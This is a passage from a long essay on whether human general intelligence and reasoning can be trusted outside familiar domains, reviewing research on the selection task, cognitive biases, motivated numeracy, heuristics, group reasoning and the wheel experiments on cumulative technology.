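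Sperber and colleagues predicted that people could do well in any domain given a suitable rule and context, and four experiments supported this. For example, if someone claims that all the mathematicians at a university can play the piano and a colleague objects that some of them can't, people might naturally look for a mathematician who can't play, and so check the mathematicians and the people who can't play. This is the correct choice, though nobody is cheating or in danger. Girotto and colleagues also found that, for the same rule, the wording and context could lead people to choose either the right or the wrong pair, whether they treated the rule as a description or as a regulation.

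Cosmides, Tooby and a colleague replied that specialised mechanisms take over before general comprehension can determine the answer. Sperber and Girotto (2002) reject this in *Use or misuse of the selection task?* and maintain that psychologists have greatly overestimated what the task can reveal about inference. Van Lier and colleagues, who favour a mechanism for detecting cheats, concede that people solve some versions that involve no social exchange and fail some that do.

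Sperber and Girotto seem to have the stronger argument. The task shows that people's answers depend heavily on how a problem is presented, but it is weak evidence for any particular mechanism or for the claim that people lack a general ability to reason. Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, summarises a theory on which people intuitively pick the cards that match the rule, and pick the ones that might be counterexamples only when they deliberate. If this is correct, people have a procedure that works on any subject, but they often answer before using it.

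### How a general ability could have evolved

Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* reports that when the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman asked Tooby in 2006 what he made of general intelligence, Tooby answered, "To heck if I know!" But Cosmides and Tooby had proposed a partial explanation. They distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which finds solutions to new ones. People have both kinds. A desert ant that wanders far in search of food and then walks straight home has the dedicated kind.

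Cosmides and Tooby think that improvisation requires more than general rules such as the laws of logic and probability. These rules apply to everything because they contain no information about anything in particular, and a mind without such information has too many possibilities to consider. Someone who can take any of ten actions at each of eight steps has 100 million possible plans. If knowledge of the subject leaves only two sensible actions at each step, the number of plans falls to 256.

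This is a good argument against general rules that have no knowledge to work with. Wheeler and Atkinson point out in *Domains, Brains and Evolution* that a general mechanism could use specialised information, just as one memory can store facts about both plants and people. They still expected such a design to lose to more specialised ones, partly because of the artificial intelligence of the time. That reason is much weaker now that general-purpose AI systems outperform specialised programs at many tasks.

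Cosmides and Tooby think that improvisation became possible when human ancestors had many specialised mechanisms that could work together. A !Kung hunter in southern Africa poisons his arrows with the larvae of one local beetle. Evolution could have prepared him for living things, projectiles and prey, though not for this beetle, and his method combines these familiar kinds in a new way. Cosmides and Tooby infer that improvisation should stall when a problem contains something genuinely new, and they think it does stall.

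Using local facts also creates a risk. "The mushrooms here are edible" may be true in one valley and fatally wrong three miles away, so a mind that stores the fact also has to store where it holds. Cosmides and Tooby call the system that tracks these limits scope syntax. Without it, a mind would apply facts where they are false and infer further errors from them.

In *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Kanazawa complains that Cosmides and Tooby never explain how the specialised mechanisms combine. They admit that nobody has a full explanation.

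In *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) give general mechanisms a larger role. They agree that a blank-slate mind could not work, because it could not tell which problems mattered. But they argue that motives are enough to solve this. Hunger gives a child a goal without specifying how to reach it. The child can cry for a parent, copy someone who has found food or make a plan, and feeling full shows that the method worked. Selection could therefore favour any general ability that helped satisfy such motives, even if every solution was new.

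Changes in climate would have created plenty of new problems. Chiappe and MacDonald cite pollen records showing that Europe switched repeatedly between moist forest and cold, dry steppe over the past million years, and other evidence that the climate sometimes changed within decades. They describe general mechanisms as "fallible but powerful". Their examples include analogy and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

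Kanazawa has almost the opposite picture of the past. He believes life on the African savanna hardly changed during the Pleistocene, from about 1.6 million to 10,000 years ago, and that our ancestors' specialised mechanisms solved nearly all their problems. The exceptions were occasional unprecedented events, such as lightning setting fire to the brush near a camp, a drought destroying the usual foods, or a flood cutting someone off from the rest of the band. He argues that general intelligence evolved as one more specialised mechanism, for solving novel problems, and that it matters so much today only because we live among cars, books and computers.

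This theory requires new problems to have been common enough to shape the brain, but so rare that intelligence was otherwise of little use. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011), in *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content*, doubt that rare emergencies affecting a few people at a time could have had such an effect. They think it more likely that general mechanisms evolved for every situation that existing adaptations handled badly, including familiar ones that had become too complicated, such as life in a large group. The assumption that new problems were rare is also doubtful, since by the end of the Pleistocene foragers lived in habitats ranging from hot deserts to arctic tundra.

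### Testing intelligence against familiar problems

Kanazawa's theory predicts that more intelligent people will be better at new problems but no better at ones our ancestors faced. Kaufman and colleagues tested this with the card task.

Their measure of intelligence was *g*, a statistical factor that reflects the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. *g* describes how people differ, so it is not the same thing as general intelligence, which is an ability that a person has. Legs are essential for running, but since nearly everyone has two, the number of legs explains almost none of the differences in running speed. Similarly, a general ability that everyone had to the same degree would not show up in *g*.

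The participants were 112 pupils aged 16 to 18 at a selective college in Cambridge, England. On a computer, they had 20 seconds to read each short story, which included a rule. They then saw cards one at a time and had four seconds to decide whether they needed to turn each one over. Of the 70 cards, 25 concerned arbitrary rules ("If the soda is diet, then it has to be in a purple container"), 20 concerned precautions and 25 concerned social exchange. Kaufman and colleagues calculated *g* from tests of abstract patterns, verbal reasoning, mental rotation, learning of word pairs and triples, working memory and speed.

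The pupils were right about more than 85 percent of the cards for rules about precautions and exchange, and did significantly worse on arbitrary rules. This agrees with the earlier experiments. But pupils with higher *g* tended to be more accurate on all three kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | Correlation of accuracy with *g* | Corrected for the card test's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 0.25 | 0.36 |
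| Precaution | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Social exchange | 0.44 | 0.51 |

A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Kanazawa's theory implies correlations near zero in the last two rows. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the correlation for arbitrary rules was lowest because scores on those cards were less consistent. The last column corrects for this in the standard way, by dividing each correlation by the square root of the card test's reliability, and most of the difference remains. But this analysis included only 111 pupils, so the exact order is uncertain.

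Kanazawa could object that reading about motorcycles on a screen is a new kind of problem, even though the underlying exchange is old. That might explain why intelligence helped with the social exchange problems, but not why it helped at least as much with them as with the problems about purple containers. The pupils' reading speed does not seem to explain the result either, because accuracy on social exchange had the same correlation, 0.33, with mental rotation as with verbal reasoning.

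Kaufman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which everyone who solved an abstract version of the task also solved a version about exchange, while only 28 percent of those who failed the abstract version solved the one about exchange. This too is hard to reconcile with an intelligence that works only on new problems.

Van Lier and colleagues reached a different conclusion in three experiments that used Cosmides's original stories. In the first, students took a three-question test of whether they could resist an obvious but wrong answer. Their scores correlated at 0.38 with performance on a descriptive rule, but the correlation with performance on a rule about exchange was 0.16 and not statistically significant. In the second, pupils of about 17 did better than pupils of about 15 on the descriptive rule, but no better on the rule about exchange.

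In the third and most informative experiment, some of the 281 students had to remember a pattern of dots while choosing their cards. This made them worse at the descriptive rule but had no detectable effect on the rule about exchange, which suggests that people can spot cheats with little effort.

The first experiment is much weaker evidence against a role for intelligence. Only 54 students had the rule about exchange, and each solved a single problem. A correlation of 0.16 in a group this small is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.4. That range includes the correlation Kaufman and colleagues found for precautions and comes close to the one they found for exchange.

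Both sets of results could be right. Intelligence may help people understand a story about exchange, after which finding the cheat is easy. Van Lier and colleagues gave students the dots only after the students had read the story. They report that performance on exchange did suffer in an earlier experiment, where people had a second task before reading the story. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that general mechanisms contribute too, without denying that specialised ones exist.

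### Evidence from other animals

If general intelligence evolved from abilities that other animals share, those animals should show signs of it. Chiappe and MacDonald describe an experiment in which a biologist hung meat from a perch on a long string. Some ravens got the meat by pulling up a length of string with the beak, holding it down with a foot and pulling again. Ravens can grip things by instinct, but the sequence was new, and the birds that found it did so suddenly rather than by trial and error. Bird groups with relatively large forebrains also invent more ways of getting food. House sparrows, for example, have learned to open the automatic doors of a bus station by setting off the sensors.

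Other researchers look for a general factor, *g*. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* describes the usual method, which is to give animals different tests and see whether one factor accounts for a substantial part of the variation in their scores, typically more than 30 percent. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, compared species instead of individuals and found that primate species differ most in the abilities most closely tied to *g*. They take this as evidence against the view that the mind consists almost entirely of specialised mechanisms.

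Evidence from comparing species needs separate treatment from evidence from comparing individuals within a species. A species might be good at everything because it has a large brain, even if its members show no consistent differences. Within a species, a healthy, calm or hungry animal may do better on every test that offers food, whatever its intelligence. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that, similarly, harmful mutations in people could impair many separate mechanisms at once.

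A general factor can appear even when no ability is common to all the tests. Suppose there are three unrelated abilities, A, B and C, which vary equally. One test depends on A and B, another on B and C, and the last on A and C. Each pair of tests shares one ability, so their scores correlate at 0.5. Principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising such scores, would produce a single factor that accounts for two thirds of the variation. The factor would be a useful summary, but nothing in the animal would correspond to it.

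The evidence still has some value. If many tasks use some of the same abilities, being good at one of them is a reason to expect success at another, but not at a task that uses none of those abilities.

### One capacity or many

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel go further and deny that general intelligence is a single capacity. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they define it as the ability to use information to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to combine them into one scale.

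Suppose Ann solves 90 percent of problems about people and 40 percent of problems about machines, while Ben solves 50 and 70 percent. If both subjects count equally, Ann has the higher average, 65 percent to 60. If machines count twice as much, Ben does, 63 percent to 57. No fact about Ann or Ben determines which weighting is right.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel focus mainly on AI systems, which can be far better than people at some tasks and make errors at others that few people would make. They give the example of image-recognition programs that confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. But they think human abilities are uneven too. People learn languages easily and find abstract logic hard, and optical illusions that fool nearly everyone might look ridiculous to a creature that did not share them. Such errors do not show that a person or a machine lacks general intelligence. Excelling at one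 kind of task, such as an IQ test, also does not justify assuming ability at others.

They allow that IQ tests may measure something that correlates with a wider set of abilities in humans. Kaufman and colleagues' results support this, because pupils who were good at abstract patterns also tended to be good at catching cheats. Yudkowsky and Soares, who also hold that generality comes in degrees, could accept much of this. Their argument requires abilities that work well outside the conditions in which they evolved, but not a single scale of intelligence.

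### What carries over to a new subject

The accounts differ on why human reasoning about something remote, such as the distance of a galaxy, can be trusted. On Cosmides and Tooby's view, people can reason about such a problem by finding familiar elements in it. A distant fire looks fainter than a near one, and an astronomer can use the same relation to judge the distance of a star of known brightness. This reasoning is reliable only to the extent that the new case resembles the old one, and scope syntax cannot mark the limits of the old case if nobody has ever reached them.

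Chiappe and MacDonald's general mechanisms depend less on familiar elements, so they give more reason to expect that people can form good hypotheses about galaxies. But in their account, people judge whether a solution has worked by whether it satisfies a motive. A hunter can tell that his trap was a good idea when his stomach is full, but no motive is satisfied only when a belief about a galaxy is true, since a false explanation can satisfy even curiosity, the motive that comes closest.

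Kanazawa's theory may be the most encouraging, since he holds that intelligence evolved to solve novel problems. But even if the theory were true, those problems were fires and floods, where a wrong answer had consequences within hours, while a mistake about the distance of a galaxy would have had none. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give no general reason to trust or distrust human reasoning, and on their view we have to look at how well people reason in each domain.

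*g* cannot settle the matter, because it is derived from correlations, which measure how people rank against one another rather than how often they are right. Suppose the most intelligent tenth of a population is right about 30 percent of questions in some new subject and everyone else is right about 10 percent. Intelligence would then predict success in that subject, even though the most intelligent people would be wrong about 70 percent of the time.

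## Whether more intelligent people are less biased

A pupil who does better than her classmates on the four-card task may still share many of their biases. Some of those biases may have evolved, because natural selection can favour a way of judging that is often wrong over one that is usually right.

### Cheap mistakes and costly ones

A forager hears a rustle in the grass. If he runs and it was only the wind, he has made a false positive error and wasted a little energy. If he ignores a leopard, he has made a false negative error and may die. *Error Management Theory* (Haselton and Buss, 2000) points out that nobody can minimise both kinds of error at once when the evidence is uncertain. Anything that makes the forager less likely to ignore a leopard also makes him more likely to run from the wind.

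According to their theory, if one of the two errors was regularly more harmful over evolutionary history, selection should have biased people towards the other, even if they then made more errors overall. Engineers similarly make fire alarms oversensitive because a missed fire is much worse than a false alarm.

Suppose a needless flight costs the forager 1 unit, staying near a predator costs him 100, and correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability that there is a predator, staying costs 100p on average and running costs 1 − p. Running is better when:

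100p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/101

So he should run whenever the chance of a predator is above about 1 percent. Suppose leopards cause 20 of every 1,000 rustles, and he cannot tell which ones.

| Rule | Errors per 1,000 rustles | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never run | 20 | 2,000 |
| Always run | 980 | 980 |

A forager who always runs makes 49 times as many errors as one who never runs, but his errors do less than half as much harm in total. His alarms are false 98 percent of the time.

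*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) applies the theory to many other biases, from misjudging when an approaching object will arrive to misjudging one's own social future. Haselton and Buss tested it on how men and women read each other's intentions. They reasoned that an ancestral woman lost more by trusting a man who then abandoned her than by doubting one who was committed, so women should tend to underestimate men's commitment. In their first experiment, 217 students used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate statements such as that men tend to be afraid of long-term commitments. On avoiding commitment, women rated men 4.52 on average, while men rated other men 3.96. A second experiment with 289 people found the same bias.

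These results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence that women are wrong. Men may be too generous about other men, so the difference in ratings doesn't show which sex is closer to the truth. The second experiment also used men's ratings of themselves, but Haselton and Buss acknowledge that people tend to flatter themselves.

### False alarms and false beliefs

The forager who runs at every rustle need not believe anything false, since he may know that the chance of a leopard is only 2 percent. McKay and Efferson therefore distinguish biased behaviour from biased belief. They argue that error management theory makes a new claim only if it assumes that people have a limited ability to estimate probabilities accurately. The mind might then produce the right behaviour through a false belief.

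The difference matters to the argument from general intelligence because people use beliefs as premises for further conclusions. Suppose the forager hears 50 rustles in a day. If his bias affects only when he runs, and he still thinks each rustle has a 2 percent chance of being a leopard, he will expect about one leopard that day, and the bias won't distort his other beliefs. If he believes every rustle is a leopard, he will conclude that the valley is full of them and may move his family somewhere worse.

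In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether evolution has ever favoured false beliefs for their own sake. They set demanding conditions for a belief to qualify. It must have been useful systematically, not by occasional luck. People must really hold it, rather than merely act as if it were true out of caution. And the belief itself must have been useful, which rules out false beliefs that are only a side effect of a useful but biased system.

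McKay and Dennett think that only positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable views of oneself and one's prospects, qualify among the candidates they considered. Millikan (2010) questions whether even these meet the conditions. Wilson and Lynn (2010) think that useful false beliefs are common but that positive illusions are a poor example of them.

If McKay and Dennett are right, selection has directly favoured few kinds of false belief, which helps the argument from general intelligence. But positive illusions are an exception. Someone who overrates her abilities may also overrate her theories, and in a subject like cosmology there may be little to correct her.

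### Which errors intelligent people avoid

General intelligence might let people notice and correct their biases, whatever the cause. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested this in seven studies, reported in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), and found that many well-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. In a further experiment, people with higher cognitive ability were better at avoiding four other biases. The table gives examples of both kinds.

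| Bias | Example | Do more able people avoid it better? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimating a higher price after seeing an irrelevant high number | No |
| Framing | Preferring a treatment with 90 percent survival to one with 10 percent mortality | No |
| Sunk cost | Sitting through a dull film because the ticket was expensive | No |
| Myside bias | Judging evidence by whether it favours one's own side | No |
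| Denominator neglect | Preferring 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 | Yes |
| Probability matching | Guessing red 70 percent of the time, instead of always, when 70 percent of cards are red | Yes |
| Belief bias | Accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable | Yes |
| Matching bias | Choosing the D and the 3 in the four-card task because the rule mentions them | Yes |

Stanovich and West's explanation is that intelligence helps people override a tempting answer, but only if something alerts them that they need to. A typical test of belief bias alerts them by telling them to ignore whether the statements are true. It might ask them to assume that everything that is smoked is good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, and then to judge whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health, which it does. More able people are better at ignoring whether the statements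 are true when told to.

Studies of myside bias usually contain no such warning. In one experiment, Stanovich and West told some American participants that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 percent thought the United States should ban it. Other participants read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51 percent thought Germany should ban it. The statistics were real figures for the Explorer. People above the median in intelligence showed as much bias as those below it.

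Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could notice the inconsistency. *What intelligence tests miss*, an article from the British Psychological Society, reports that framing, anchoring and several other classic biases are also largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version. People usually see only one version in ordinary life too. For example, a voter reads about a scandal in her own party without reading about an identical one in the other party.

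Most participants in this research were university students, who vary less in ability than the general population, and this makes correlations smaller. If a bias had a correlation of −0.3 with ability in the whole population, and students varied half as much in ability, the correlation among students would be about −0.16. But this cannot explain all the results, because several correlations were zero. When Stanovich and West looked at 15 opinions on which people were biased towards their own side, such as smokers' views on the harm of second-hand smoke, the more able half of participants was no less biased on any of them.

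Myside bias may be unrelated to intelligence among university students but not among people in general. Toplak, West and Stanovich gave younger people five reasoning tasks, including one that measured how readily they thought of arguments against their own position, and found that performance on all five was related to cognitive ability.

Other researchers doubt that rationality is separate from intelligence at all. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.54 between the two among 331 people. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Timothy Bates of 1,570 twins. They took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which asks, for example, what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say 10 cents,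 but the answer is 5 cents. Bates found that adding a separate factor for rationality did not explain the scores any better than general ability alone.

Bates concludes that irrationality is one of the best measures of IQ, rather than something IQ tests miss. That goes too far, because his test had only a few questions, each with a right answer that anyone can check by simple arithmetic. It did not measure whether people judge evidence more favourably when it supports their own side. His result is compatible with those of Stanovich and West, who also found that ability helps people avoid some errors. The errors that ability does not help people avoid matter more to the argument from general intelligence, because a person thinking about the origin of the universe or the basis of morality is rarely warned which intuition to set aside.

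### Skin cream and gun control

Intelligence could even make bias worse, if clever people use it to defend what they already think. The best-known evidence for this is *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). The researchers tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers, and gave each of them the results of a fictional experiment.

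Some participants saw results for a new skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The last column, which participants did not see, shows that people did better without the cream. The obvious shortcuts give the opposite answer, because more cream users got better than got worse (223 against 75), and more people got better with the cream than without it (223 against 107). *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* uses the same four numbers to illustrate the mistake of comparing totals instead of proportions.

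Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The columns gave the number of cities where crime went up and where it went down. For both topics, Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the right answer.

Overall, 59 percent of participants were wrong, which is worse than chance. The most numerate tenth were right 75 percent of the time on the skin cream question but only 57 percent of the time on the gun question.

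People's politics had no noticeable effect on their answers about the cream, but a large effect on their answers about guns. People with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to answer the gun question correctly when the data supported their political side than when the data contradicted it. Among people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points.

Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that numerate people do the arithmetic only when they dislike the answer the table suggests at first glance. That answer is wrong, and working out the proportions shows them that the data favour their side. Less numerate people may dislike the first answer just as much, but are less able to find the right one. Numeracy therefore helps mainly when the correct answer is the one a person prefers.

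This account of people's motives resembles Plantinga's doubt that useful beliefs have to be true. One citizen's opinion has almost no effect on gun laws or crime, so being wrong does her no harm. But if she disagrees with her friends, she may lose their trust. A false belief can then serve her better than a true one, even if she has none of the strange desires that Plantinga had to give Paul in his example.

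The evidence that numeracy makes bias worse was never very strong. The gap was 20 points larger among numerate people, but the margin of error was 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points. The figures for the most numerate tenth came from only about 110 people, divided between the two topics.

Later studies have mostly failed to find the effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. One of the mixed studies, by Persson and colleagues (2021), was preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to an analysis plan in advance. Some other researchers classify it as a failure.

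Kahan and a colleague had replied that small or unrepresentative samples might explain some of the failures. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered replication with 2,355 people from a panel chosen to represent the American population. They used the original numbers and five political topics, including gun control, immigration and taxation.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped them almost equally whether or not the answer suited them, so its estimated effect on bias was practically zero. On gun control alone, the pattern was nearly the reverse of the original study's result. The less numerate half were 19 points more likely to be right when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points for the more numerate half. That difference between the halves was not statistically significant, so it is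 not good evidence that numeracy reduces bias either.

*Motivated reasoning about climate change* also gives little support to the original finding. More numerate participants were better at distinguishing between two fictional studies with different outcomes, but the results were inconclusive about whether numeracy changed how much people favoured the conclusion they already believed.

The larger replication is the better guide, and it separates accuracy from impartiality, which are easy to confuse. Suppose Clara reads 60 percent of political tables correctly when they favour her side and 51 percent when they don't, while Dan manages 49 and 40 percent. Clara's ability makes her more accurate than Dan, but both do nine points worse when the tables don't favour their side, so she is no more impartial than he is.

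People with opposing political biases can correct each other. If a liberal misreads a table about guns, a conservative will probably point it out. But if everyone had the same bias about a subject, the most intelligent people could share it too, and there would be no opponents to point out the mistake.

### Heuristics that suit their surroundings

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks researchers are too quick to treat heuristics as a source of error. He calls a heuristic ecologically rational if it suits the structure of the environment where people use it. On this view, a quick rule that ignores most of the available information can be more accurate than a careful method that uses all of it.

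One of his examples is the recognition heuristic. Someone who has to say which of two cities is larger, and has heard of only one, should choose the one they recognize. This usually works because people hear more about large cities.

Suppose there are 100 cities and a visitor has heard of 50. If we pick two cities at random, the chances are about one half that she recognises exactly one, one quarter that she recognises both and one quarter that she recognises neither. Suppose the heuristic is right 80 percent of the time, what she knows about pairs of familiar cities gives her the right answer 60 percent of the time, and she guesses when she recognises neither. Her overall accuracy is:

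(0.505 × 0.8) + (0.2475 × 0.6) + (0.2475 × 0.5) ≈ 0.68

A local who has heard of all 100 cities cannot use the heuristic. If his other knowledge is no better than hers, he will be right only 60 percent of the time.

Simple rules sometimes do better on real data too. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared several methods on 20 real prediction problems. One rule used only the most useful clue on which two options differed, and it was correct in about 71 percent of new cases. Multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together, was correct in about 68 percent. Regression had fitted the original data slightly better, but partly by fitting accidental patterns that did not recur.

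Gigerenzer is right that using a heuristic is not in itself a failure of intelligence. Some biases that intelligent people share with everyone else may be side effects of useful heuristics. In the car experiment, though, judging the same statistics differently did not obviously make participants more accurate.

His defence also offers little support for beliefs about remote subjects. The recognition heuristic works for cities because a city's size affects how often people hear about it. A theory about the origin of the universe may be famous because it is simple, comforting or old, which need not have much to do with whether it is true. The more a heuristic's success depends on the match between the rule and its surroundings, the less reason there is to expect it to succeed elsewhere.

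### Reasoning in groups

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer a different defence of human reasoning, arguing that it evolved mainly for exchanging arguments, so that people could persuade others and decide when to let others persuade them. A person trying to win an argument needs reasons for her own side, and her opponent can supply the rest. They therefore regard myside bias as a normal feature of producing arguments. They think people are much more careful when they evaluate arguments from someone who disagrees.

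If so, people should reason better in groups than alone, provided they disagree at first and want to find the right answer. Results from the four-card task support this. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the version with letters and numbers to students who worked either alone or in groups of five or six. Nine percent of the individuals chose the right cards, compared with 75 percent of the groups.

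Discussion seems to have helped people find an answer that none of them would have found alone. If each member has a 9 percent chance of solving the puzzle alone, the chance that at least one of them will is 1 − 0.91⁵, or 38 percent, in a group of five, and 43 percent in a group of six. Even if a member who solved it always convinced the others, fewer than half of the groups would succeed that way.

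In *What Is the Function of Reasoning?*, the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci (2020) criticises the evolutionary part of the theory. He argues that Mercier and Sperber must assume that people benefit from getting others to believe whatever they themselves already believe, and that this assumption is poorly supported and false. Some simple cases support him. A forager who knows where the ripest fruit is may eat better if nobody else believes it. If he wrongly thinks a river is safe to cross, he gains nothing by convincing his brothers.

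Mercier and Sperber could reply that people mostly argue when they need others to agree with them, for example about where the band should camp. But that would explain a bias in favour of conclusions it is useful to persuade others of, which are not always the ones the speaker believes. Dogramaci's objection gives good reason to doubt their account of why myside bias evolved. It does not cast doubt on the experiment's result, because groups could reason better than individuals whatever reasoning evolved for.

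The individual students did badly at a puzzle they were capable of understanding, so the low scores of people working alone underestimate what human reasoning can achieve. It is less clear how widely groups have this advantage. Once someone points out why the 7 matters in the card task, the others can check the explanation themselves, but people who argue about whether lying is always wrong may have no comparable way to settle the matter.

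Discussion also depends on members having different views. In the card task, students who chose different cards had to explain their choices to each other. A group that agrees from the start may only collect more arguments for its opinion. If its members value loyalty as much as Kahan and colleagues suggest, anyone with doubts also has a reason to keep quiet. Even experts may not disagree, because trained scientists retain some of the same false intuitions as everyone else.

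## The wheel experiment and technology without understanding

People can also benefit from each other's discoveries without exchanging arguments. A young hunter who copies the bow of the best shot in camp gets a good bow, even if neither knows why it works. How strongly new technology supports the argument from general intelligence therefore depends on how much people had to understand to create it.

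Researchers disagree about how humans came to have such good tools. Pinker thinks humans occupy a "cognitive niche", in which they survive by working out what causes what and using that to invent tools and traps, often within a single lifetime. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study how cultures evolve, think humans occupy a "cultural niche". In their view, a bow or a kayak is too complicated for one person to work out. Many people made small improvements over generations, often without knowing why these worked, and others copied whatever worked best.

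### A wheel with four weights

In 2019, Boyd, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment with students in Lille, France, that tested the second account. The students had to make a wheel roll down a ramp as quickly as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes, according to Arizona State University's *Can technology improve even though people don’t understand what they are doing?* (2019). Each weight had 12 possible positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements.

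The wheel's speed depended on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Moment of inertia measures how hard it is to make something spin, and it is lower when the weights are close to the axle. Moving the top weight or the downhill weight outwards helped the wheel start turning, but also raised its moment of inertia. A good compromise was to keep every weight except the top one close to the axle.

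The researchers arranged 70 students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned more if the next person in the chain did well, which gave them a reason to pass on good designs. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Five pairs tested their understanding of inertia and five the centre of mass.

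| | First student in the chain | Fifth student in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 123.6 metres per hour | 145.7 metres per hour |
| Time to roll one metre at that speed | 29 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Average test score out of 10 | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The fastest possible wheel would have travelled at about 154 metres per hour. The chains therefore closed almost three quarters of the gap between the first students' wheels and that wheel, but the students' test scores did not improve.

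The finding about speed is firmer than the one about understanding. The researchers estimated that understanding scores changed by between −0.34 and +0.25 points from one student to the next. At +0.25 points per step, scores would rise by one point out of ten over the four steps from the first student to the fifth, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

### Passing on theories

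Another 70 students did the same task, but also wrote a short theory of what made the wheel faster and passed it on with their designs. Passing on theories had little effect on speed or understanding. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both inertia and the centre of mass. Fifteen received a theory about inertia alone, 17 about the centre of mass alone, and 18 received one that covered neither.

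Students with a theory about one factor did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other. Those who had read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built balanced wheels, so they had little chance to see how well an unbalanced wheel could do.

In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* (2025), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues studied this effect with 200 people. They gave 40 people no theory and the rest one of four theories. One misleading theory was that the wheel is faster when the vertical weights are further out than the horizontal ones. Everyone then had five paid attempts at arranging the weights and learned the wheel's speed after each. Finally, they chose one more arrangement for triple pay and wrote down their own theory.

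| Theory | Wrote it after receiving it | Wrote it after receiving no theory |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45% | 0% |
| Inertia only | 63% | 43% |
| Centre of mass only | 45% | 18% |
| Misleading | 30% | 0% |

The difference for inertia could be due to chance, but the others are clear. People who received the misleading theory tried about as many different arrangements as everyone else, but mostly ones that fitted the theory. On the final attempt, their wheels were not clearly slower than those of people who received no theory. The people with the misleading theory had quick, accurate feedback and a financial reason to use it, but many of them never tried the arrangements that would have shown it was wrong.

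Professional engineers can make the same kind of mistake. Derex and colleagues describe early aircraft gas turbines whose blades were attached too close to their hot section, so the disc holding them overheated. Engineers coped by making the disc out of a heavy, expensive steel. It took them almost ten years to find that they could attach the blades further from the heat instead.

### Whether the students understood more than the test showed

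In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the researcher Olivier Morin points out that imperfect understanding is still some understanding. The students in Lille did not move the weights at random and tended to avoid arrangements that were bad for both acceleration and speed. Derex and his co-workers accept that intelligence played some part.

The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues found that "no difference" was always the wrong answer on the test. According to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, students may have assumed that each of the three answers was right about equally often. A student who chose "no difference" for a third of the pairs could score only 6.7 on average, even if she was right about all the others. A student who ignored that option and tossed a coin to choose between the other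 two would score 5 on average, more than the students in Lille did. So their scores are a poor measure of how much they understood.

For *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the wheel in Lyon and used longer tests without the "no difference" option. This time, understanding improved along the chains as the wheels got faster. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues (2022) found the same when students received only partial or degraded information about earlier designs. They think people use what they know about physical objects to work out how a tool should be designed, rather than copying blindly.

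A third version of the experiment complicates this. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues tested 90 people in Gothenburg, using the original ten pairs of wheels without the "no difference" option. Test scores rose only slightly along the chains, and people with higher scores did not build faster wheels. But people who built faster wheels wrote better theories, and the theories improved over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels rather than comparing pictures of them.

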